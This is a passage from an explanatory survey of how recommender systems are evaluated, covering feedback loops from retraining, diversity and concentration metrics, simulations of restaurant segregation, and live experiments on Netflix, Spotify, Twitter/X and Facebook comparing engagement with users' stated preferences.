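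Other work uses more demanding checks or more realistic simulations. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks simulated users against the outcomes of 55 real A/B tests of food recommendations, and reports that giving these users a daily-life context makes their signals more reliable. It acknowledges that its simulation may omit details that affect real decisions, such as thumbnails. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) adds images, a realistic interface and a model of fatigue to its simulation.

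A simulated user may share the errors of the recommender it is testing, because both usually assume that people will like things similar to what they liked before, and both learn about a person from the same log. If a job site has never shown someone engineering vacancies, the log has no record of their interest in engineering, and the simulated user may score a list without those vacancies higher. Both may also rely on the same text. The recommender could rank a fraudulent vacancy highly because its description is convincing, the simulated user could choose it for the same reason, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

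Simulated users may be more useful for finding possible faults than for choosing the best system. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites evidence that they can differ systematically from real people. Its own simulated user examines recommendation lists and browsing sessions and reports specific problems with supporting evidence, instead of giving a single score. A person can check a reported problem against the list more easily than they can check a simulated user's vote for one system over another.

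## How ranking and retraining narrow what people see

An offline test uses a fixed log, but a deployed system keeps adding to its log and retraining on it. An option that ranks slightly lower at first can get less exposure, collect fewer clicks and then rank lower still. Researchers often call the result a loss of diversity, but that term covers several outcomes that need not occur together. One person may see less variety, different people may see more of the same options as each other, or attention may concentrate on fewer options.

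### Variety, overlap and concentration

Category entropy measures the variety in one person's list. If $p_c$ is the share of the list that belongs to category $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

It is 0 when every item comes from one category and 1 when the list is split evenly between two. The Jaccard index measures the similarity of two people's lists, $A$ and $B$, as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

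$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Gini coefficient measures concentration. If option $i$ appears $x_i$ times, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $n$ options, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

It is 0 when all options appear equally often, and it approaches 1 when one option in a large catalogue gets all the attention.

Suppose a job site has two users and four vacancies, two in nursing (N1 and N2) and two in teaching (T1 and T2). The table compares three systems the site could use.

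| System | First user sees | Second user sees | Entropy of each list | Overlap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N1, N2 | T1, T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | N1, T1 | N1, T1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | all four | all four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

System 2 gives each user more variety than system 1, but it also makes users' lists identical and leaves two vacancies unseen. System 3 shows every vacancy equally often, but the lists are still identical.

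Low variety in recommendations can keep a job seeker from discovering another occupation, while high concentration on a few jobs leaves some employers without applicants. Recall and nDCG are averages of scores calculated separately for each person, so neither measures how much people's recommendations overlap or how concentrated they are on a few items.

### How one lucky click becomes a lasting lead

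The two equally appealing vacancies from the examination model show how a feedback loop can start by chance. Each has an appeal of 0.2, and job seekers examine the first place with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. Suppose the site ranks the vacancy with more past clicks first and updates the order after every 100 displays. Vacancy A happens to get the first click.

In the next 100 displays, A gets about 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 clicks and B gets about 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6. A keeps first place, and the same happens in each later round. After five rounds, A has gained about 90 clicks and B about 30. Even if B had an appeal of 0.4, twice A's, it would average only 12 clicks per round and usually stay second.

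An offline test on this log would favour the system that produced it. About 75% of the clicks are on A, so a system that ranks A first has a recall@1 of 0.75 and an nDCG of 0.91. A system that ranks B first has a recall@1 of 0.25 and an nDCG of 0.72, although the vacancies are equally good. If B had received the lucky click, the scores would be reversed. Dividing the click rates by the examination probabilities would reveal the tie, but an engineer who only checks how well the system predicts clicks would see good results.

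### Early and recent simulations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and compared several common algorithms with an ideal recommender based on how much each user would value each item. When they trained the algorithms once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity under the ideal recommender. When they retrained the algorithms at every step, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, with no matching gain in the value users got from the items. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users also tended to get less value.

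Two algorithms in these simulations made users similar to one another to about the same degree, but one concentrated consumption on fewer items. Chaney and colleagues also warned that evaluations using logs from a deployed system favour new systems that resemble it, as in the example of the two vacancies.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. The simulations varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user chooses from the recommendations. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient, a measure of how concentrated purchases are across all items, rose from 0.71 when users never chose from one algorithm's recommendations to 0.95 when they always did. With that algorithm and two others, the average overlap between users' purchases more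 than doubled. On Last.fm, concentration and overlap changed much less, and each person's listening became more evenly spread as adoption rose.

In the simulation, individual variety also fell over time at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations cannot be the whole explanation. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered came from their own past favourites, which built some repetition into the model.

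The reported fall in individual variety may partly reflect people trying new things, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculated each person's Gini coefficient only over items that the person had already consumed. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and nothing else gets a score of 0, which counts as perfectly even. If they then buy tea once, the score rises to 0.41, which counts as less variety. Entropy, with coffee and tea as separate categories, rises from 0 to 0.44, indicating more variety.

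### Restaurants in four US metropolitan areas

Any number of people can watch a film, but a restaurant has limited space and customers have to travel to it. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (October 2026), Weng, Mauro and colleagues simulated Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago with both constraints. They used phone location data from 2016 and 2017 to reproduce the daily schedules of 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas, with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each income quarter.

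The simulation changed only where people went to eat. For each food trip, an algorithm recommended up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and the resident chose one. Once a venue had received 1.5 times its usual number of visits from these residents, the algorithm stopped recommending it for the rest of the week. The researchers retrained each algorithm every week on the previous four months of visits and ran the simulation for about three years. In a comparison run, they trained each algorithm only once.

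They measured how evenly each person spent time around people from the four income quarters. If $\tau_q$ is the share of a person's exposure that comes from quarter $q$, the segregation score is

$$S = \frac{2}{3}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left|\tau_q - \frac{1}{4}\right|.$$

The score is 0 for someone who meets all income groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the groups give a score of 0.27. In Boston, residents' real visits gave an average score of 0.291. The table shows the Boston results for the four main algorithms. "Unvisited" means that no simulated resident had been to the venue in the previous three months.

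| Basis of the ranking | nDCG@20 | Segregation | Unvisited, weekly retraining | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues went unvisited with weekly retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. For the first algorithm in Boston, 45.8% of venues went unvisited with retraining and 15.1% without it, so retraining accounted for 67% of the loss. A venue that received no visits for four months disappeared from the training data, and the algorithm stopped recommending it. The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits.

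The most accurate algorithm ranked only places that a person had already visited. It predicted real behaviour well because people often return to familiar restaurants, but residents who always followed it stopped trying new places. This left them 15% to 21% more segregated than their real visits did. Residents of the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, and in Boston their segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

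The two algorithms that relied most on other people's visits reduced segregation by sending income groups to the same venues, but they did not increase variety across the city. Residents' visits overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as in real life, and ranking by similar people left the most venues empty in all four areas. An operator who measured only segregation would have missed this loss of customers, and measuring only nDCG would have revealed neither the segregation nor the lost customers.

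### Promoting less popular options

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the original algorithm in place and adjusts its scores:

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\hat{s} + \lambda\hat{u}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\log(2+n)}.$$

Here $s$ is a venue's original score, $n$ is the number of residents who visited it in the previous four months, and the hats mean that both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives a bigger boost to venues with few visitors.

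In Boston, researchers chose the strongest tested adjustment that lowered nDCG by no more than 15%. It reduced the share of unvisited venues by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by about 1% under the fourth. With the most accurate algorithm, segregation fell from 21% above its real level to 13%, so it was still too high. An engineer who looked only at offline accuracy would reject the adjustment, because the test measures the loss of accuracy but none of the benefits.

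Some operators may not need to accept such a large loss of accuracy. Switching from the ranking based on a person's own visits to the one based on similar venues lowered nDCG by only 4% to 5%, and it reduced segregation and the number of unvisited venues in all four areas.

Remedies tailored to each person's history did less. One such method, xQuAD, changed the number of unvisited venues by between −8.7% and +0.9%, because less popular venues made up only a small part of most people's past visits. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) describes a similar limit on calibration, which matches the mix of recommendations to the mix of a person's past choices. Calibration can restore a neglected interest, but it can reduce variety for someone whose history covers only one theme, for example by showing more care jobs to a job seeker who has clicked only on those.

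Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated 50 rounds of retraining on data about films, music and product reviews. Some of the more accurate algorithms recommended a shrinking part of the catalogue over time. On a film dataset with many ratings per person, two personalised methods, xQuAD and calibration, reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the simulation, but only when applied at high strength. Their effect was often small on a sparser dataset.

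### What a simulation can establish

The restaurant simulation is good evidence that retraining can cause venues to lose visits, since the retrained and untrained versions were otherwise the same. Its percentages are not forecasts for Boston or Chicago, because the simulated residents in the main runs followed the recommendations on every food trip, whereas real people also hear about restaurants from friends or walk past them. When the researchers lowered the adoption rate in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited, but the algorithms still ranked in the same order on segregation.

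A venue that no simulated resident visited might still have stayed open and kept most of its customers. The simulated residents were a small sample, and the researchers did not change the recorded visits of tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in each area. The four main algorithms were also fairly simple, and a more advanced one, tested only in Boston, left fewer venues unvisited (17.8%) than any of them.

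### Live experiments at Netflix and Spotify

Live experiments show that better recommendations can spread attention more widely. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a 60-day Netflix experiment from 2025 with about 8.5 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

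The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding the squares. The improvements reduced this figure by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles. The most popular 5% of titles lost some of their share, mainly to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half gained almost nothing.

All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomised, so it is stronger evidence about actual viewing than any of the simulations. It compared two versions of a personalised system, so it does not show whether either narrows viewing compared with no recommender.

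Netflix's results may differ from the simulations partly because its algorithms are better. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effect of replacing the current system. Switching to matrix factorisation, an older technique used in many simulations, would reduce engagement by 4% and make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. Recommending a wider range of titles therefore does little to diversify viewing if people don't want to watch those titles.

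Personalisation can also spread attention across a catalogue while narrowing what each person consumes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which podcast recommendations made each listener's choices less varied but made listening across all users more varied. Weng and colleagues note that this is the reverse of a pattern common in simulations. An operator who tracked only total listening would have seen an improvement.

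### Filter-bubble experiments

A filter bubble forms when a system keeps showing people content similar to what they chose before, such as political videos from one side. Many critics fear that this makes people's opinions more extreme. The claim has two parts: slanted recommendations change what people watch, and this viewing then changes what they think.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested both parts in four experiments (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, *PNAS*, 2025). They built a YouTube-like website and recruited 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as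 the previous video and one from the other.

The slanted system changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced system, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the differences in opinion between the two systems were too small to distinguish from zero, and the two exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, videos that became steadily more extreme had no more effect on opinions than videos that stayed equally extreme.

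These results are strong evidence against large, immediate effects on most viewers. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations did not draw on their viewing histories. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects that build up over months or occur only in a small, susceptible group. In other settings, narrow exposure can do harm without changing opinions, as when a job seeker misses an opportunity because they never see a suitable vacancy.

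### How people's own choices narrow what they see

People also narrow their own exposure. Under both systems in the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random from those offered. The slanted lists had a somewhat larger effect, but participants had only four options at a time and could not search for others, so their preferences could matter more on the real site.

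Other research reviewed by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Robertson and colleagues found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google Search showed them. Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extremist YouTube channels tended to be subscribers already. Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a 2024 study of YouTube, said that someone who followed its recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than people typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). However, Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts to imitate viewers and found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts towards extreme videos.

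The restaurant data show a similar mixture. Boston residents' real visits had a segregation score of 0.291, compared with 0.163 for random choices among the venues within reach, so distance alone does not explain who eats near whom. Taste, price and habit probably explain much of the difference, although some of the real visits may have followed recommendations from an app. The most accurate algorithm learned these patterns and then strengthened them.

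A click log that does not record what was displayed cannot show whether a person rarely clicked on a type of item because they were less interested in it or because they rarely saw it. Suppose that 5% of a job seeker's clicks are on engineering vacancies. If 30% of the vacancies they saw were in engineering, and these were as prominent as the rest, the person probably prefers other work. If only 5% were, the person clicked on engineering vacancies at the same rate as others, and the low number of clicks reflects what the site displayed.

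## When clicks and viewing time differ from what people want

If a log records what a site displayed, an engineer can work out which options a person clicks on most readily, but not whether the person was glad of the click afterwards. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". Recommender systems learn mainly from revealed preferences, because every visit produces clicks and viewing times, while few people answer surveys. Experiments on social networks have found that these two kinds of preferences can differ, especially for political posts, and that neither is a complete guide to what benefits a person.

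### The inversion problem

A job seeker might open a vacancy because they want the job. They might also open it out of habit, out of curiosity about an oddly high salary, or because the summary doesn't mention that the pay is all commission. A model that expects the click predicts correctly in all four cases, but the vacancy may be a good recommendation only in the first.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give that name to tasks in which engineers want to know something about a person's mind, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour. They compare these tasks to reading sonar. A crew can work out the distance to an object from the time an echo takes to return only if they know how sound travels through water. Similarly, engineers can infer preferences from clicks only if they have a theory of how preferences lead to clicks.

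Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The owner eats every bag, so the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions are accurate, but they make the owner worse off. More data of the same kind would improve the predictions without correcting the mistake.

The problem also affects software that learns from experts. A program trained on radiologists' past diagnoses learns their errors along with their skill, and those errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. An offline test that treats those diagnoses as correct would give the program a higher score for repeating the errors.

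Engineers can partly solve an inversion problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give position bias as an example. Correcting for it separates clicks due to an option's position from clicks due to its appeal, but the latter still include clicks made on impulse or out of habit.

### A model of impulse and reflection

A platform can harm its users even if its only goal is to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model of a user who has a reflective side and an impulsive side and looks at a series of posts or videos.

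The reflective side gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability $q$. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent on something else worth $W$. The impulsive side wants another item with probability $p$, and the person then continues automatically, even if the reflective side has had enough.

On average, a session has $1/(1-q)$ items that the reflective side wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that it does not. The average session length $T$ and welfare $S$, as the reflective side judges it, are therefore

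$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the person stays away and both are zero. The table shows examples with $v = 1.4$ and $W = 1$.

| Version of the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
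| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen sessions from five items to six, but one raises welfare and the other halves it. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them. An operator who kept making the feed more tempting would see activity rise steadily until people suddenly quit.

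Tempting content may also be more valuable. Suppose $v$ rises with temptation, so that $v = 1.4 + 0.8p$. Welfare then rises to a peak of 3.0 at $p = 0.5$, where sessions last six items. Session length keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.84, where people look at about ten items and get no net benefit. Activity is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to $p = 0.5$, because beyond that point welfare falls as sessions get longer.

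The model treats the reflective side's judgement as the person's real interest and assumes that people know how much they gain from a typical visit. It also assumes that everyone is equally tempted, which leaves out differences such as compulsive use by some minors. The model shows that more viewing can accompany lower welfare, but measuring how often this happens requires data from real platforms.

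### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. They used data from February 2023, before Twitter became X, and preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

The 806 participants were adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the personalised algorithm would have shown each participant, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. They reported the emotions each tweet expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For tweets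 they considered political, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the opposing side, and how the tweet changed their view of each side.

Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the same title gives the effects in standard deviations, based on how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. A positive number means a higher rating for the personalised feed.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
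|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the personalised feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They lowered readers' opinion of that side by 0.17 standard deviations.

Participants slightly preferred the personalised feed's tweets to the chronological feed's overall, but they liked the personalised political tweets less. In Twitter's internal experiments, people had also spent more time on the site with the personalised feed. Viewing time and average satisfaction were both higher with the algorithm, and the dissatisfaction appeared only when the researchers looked at political tweets separately. Even the small overall advantage is unimpressive, because a chronological feed doesn't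 select tweets for quality.

The audit measured reactions to a single snapshot of about twenty tweets, some of which people might normally have scrolled past. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The change in how participants saw the opposing side may also have been brief. Milli and colleagues cite experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

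### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and readers felt happier. The analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparison.

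The improvement was due almost entirely to removing tweets from the opposing side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common as before. Such a ranking could create an echo chamber, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. However, readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

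The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so they may have had few polite tweets from the opposing side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. An operator with a larger pool might do even better.

Ranking by stated preferences can also reduce favouritism towards one's own group. An audit by Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's news feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, though users said they valued those posts as much as others. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not have the same bias. People may favour their own race or religion only on impulse, but their own political side even on reflection. If so, ranking by stated preferences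 would weaken racial and religious bias but strengthen political bias.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts keep people on a site. In 2022 they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording only, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid text that software predicted more than 30% of readers would find toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to put people off a discussion.

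The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments. People in that group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9.2% fall) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. An index of activity on all three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on 38 related sites without the filter rose by 1.8 minutes a day. Participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. An operator who judged the filter by viewing time or advertising would have rejected it despite this improvement.

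If more activity meant greater welfare, the fall would mean people had lost something they valued. The researchers examined this in a separate online experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. Participants then stated how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. The evidence that toxicity arouses curiosity is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers welfare, and the paper's abstract, revised in May 2026, mentions only curiosity and engagement.

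A newer experiment suggests that people can lose something of value when toxic posts are hidden. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of non-toxic posts at random had no detectable effect.

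Loneliness also increased, by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. If the 2022 filter had the same effect, users became worse off as their activity fell. This does not mean that social media use is good for mental health overall. In an earlier study by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook for four weeks reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher.

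### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A platform can promote better posts as well as remove bad ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings, three of them chosen through a competition. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings.

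| Ranking | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value |
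| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings |

Across the five rankings, affective polarisation (people's dislike of the other party relative to their own) fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth, which would reverse about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. Two rankings had statistically significant effects individually: "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042).

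The effects on activity were small and varied between platforms. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X implies that its own ranking had not already maximised viewing time. A platform can therefore sometimes reduce polarisation without losing activity.

People nevertheless reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings were mainly responsible, perhaps because news can be upsetting or because these rankings displaced posts from accounts people chose to follow. The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

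Whether Add News succeeded depends on the criterion. It reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse, and it did not detectably increase their knowledge of the news, which was its original purpose. An operator who relied on satisfaction surveys would reject it, while one who wanted less political hostility might keep it. Less hostility may also benefit people who don't use the site, which a survey of users would not measure.

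Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and its result was significant at the 5% level, so it could be due to chance. Two earlier experiments with similar aims narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 and 0.96 points, which makes chance less likely. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if they also applied on phones.

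### What different kinds of engagement reveal

Some kinds of engagement match people's stated values well. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and openness to change. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then used rank correlations to compare those with each person's own values.

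Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, X's algorithm tended to promote ones that expressed other values (−0.15). The researchers looked for an explanation in how people responded to posts:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

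People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who often argues with posts could therefore see more posts to argue with.

Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation with an experiment. The correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. In a second study, X's promotion of posts was slightly aligned with Republicans' values and still misaligned with Democrats'. But the large difference between reposts and replies is a good reason not to treat all engagement alike. On a job site, saving a vacancy or applying for it is probably better evidence of interest than opening it.

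### Surveys and user controls

Many economists trust behaviour more than surveys, because people may give answers they think the researcher wants, or say they want one thing and choose another. The way researchers ask also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred a baseline feed. When people specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% the baseline, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

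Forcing people to choose between options can make their answers more realistic. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a test in which young adults spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers identified a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. An even split gives each post only 1.25 coins, so one coin for a category with a single post is weak evidence that the person dislikes it.

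Platforms already collect stated preferences through questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and controls such as "Show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Survey answers can therefore help predict what people later do. Controls have been less successful, and studies have found that people who use them often still struggle to get the recommendations they want.

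Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using small surveys to interpret large behavioural logs, because few people answer surveys. A job site might ask 2,000 people whether the vacancies they opened had been worth their time. If the vacancies they saved were usually worthwhile and the ones they closed quickly were not, engineers could give saves more weight for all users.

A satisfaction survey works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that half of a site's 10,000 users are satisfied, and that 4% of the satisfied users answer a survey but only 1% of the others do. The site would receive 200 positive answers and 50 negative ones, and would conclude that 80% of its users are satisfied. People who have already left the site don't receive the survey.

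Surveys can also mislead when people answer them too early. Someone who has just opened a convincing but fraudulent vacancy may say they want more like it, so both the survey answer and the click would wrongly suggest that the vacancy was a good recommendation. To rank vacancies by how much they benefit applicants, a site would need to ask again after the interview or the first month of work, when people know more but fewer are likely to reply.

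## What live experiments miss about lasting and indirect effects

Like a survey, an A/B test can miss a harm that people discover only months later. But when the groups differ, random assignment provides stronger evidence than any offline score that the software caused the difference.

A live experiment measures effects on some of a platform's users over a limited time, but an operator usually wants to know what would happen if everyone used the new version for years. The results can differ if effects take time to appear, if past exposure still influences people after the operator switches a system off, or if the treatment of one group affects another.

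### Effects that appear after the test ends

Suppose a job site starts promoting vacancies with exaggerated salaries. Clicks rise by 10% for two weeks, until job seekers learn to distrust the figures, then fall to 10% below their original level and stay there. A two-week test would show a 10% gain, but over twelve weeks clicks would average about 7% below their original level.

Stray and colleagues suspect that their six-month test of alternative social media feeds was long enough to capture participants' settled behaviour. They cite industry experience that people usually adjust to a new ranking in about three months. Adjustment could take longer on a site that people use only occasionally, such as one for finding a school.

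Operators can check whether gains last by running a holdback, a longer test in which one group keeps the old system, as in Netflix's 60-day experiment. Netflix's engineers had already tested each update separately, and Aridor and colleagues used the longer comparison to confirm that the effects were stable. A holdback keeps some people on a version the operator believes is worse, which is easier to justify when recommending films than medicines. Even a long holdback may include too few people to detect a rare harm.

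### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching between the feeds in both directions. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September.

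Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 1,206 had started with the chronological feed and 3,759 with the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch, and the researchers compared them with those who kept their original feed. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
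| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain its lack of significant effects.

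The policy measure, which covers issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, averaged 42.5% among people who switched the algorithm on and 37.8% among those who stayed with the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point difference runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. An operator who measured only those outcomes would have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence.

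The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often, and political activists' posts 27% more often, than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds available to these people contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

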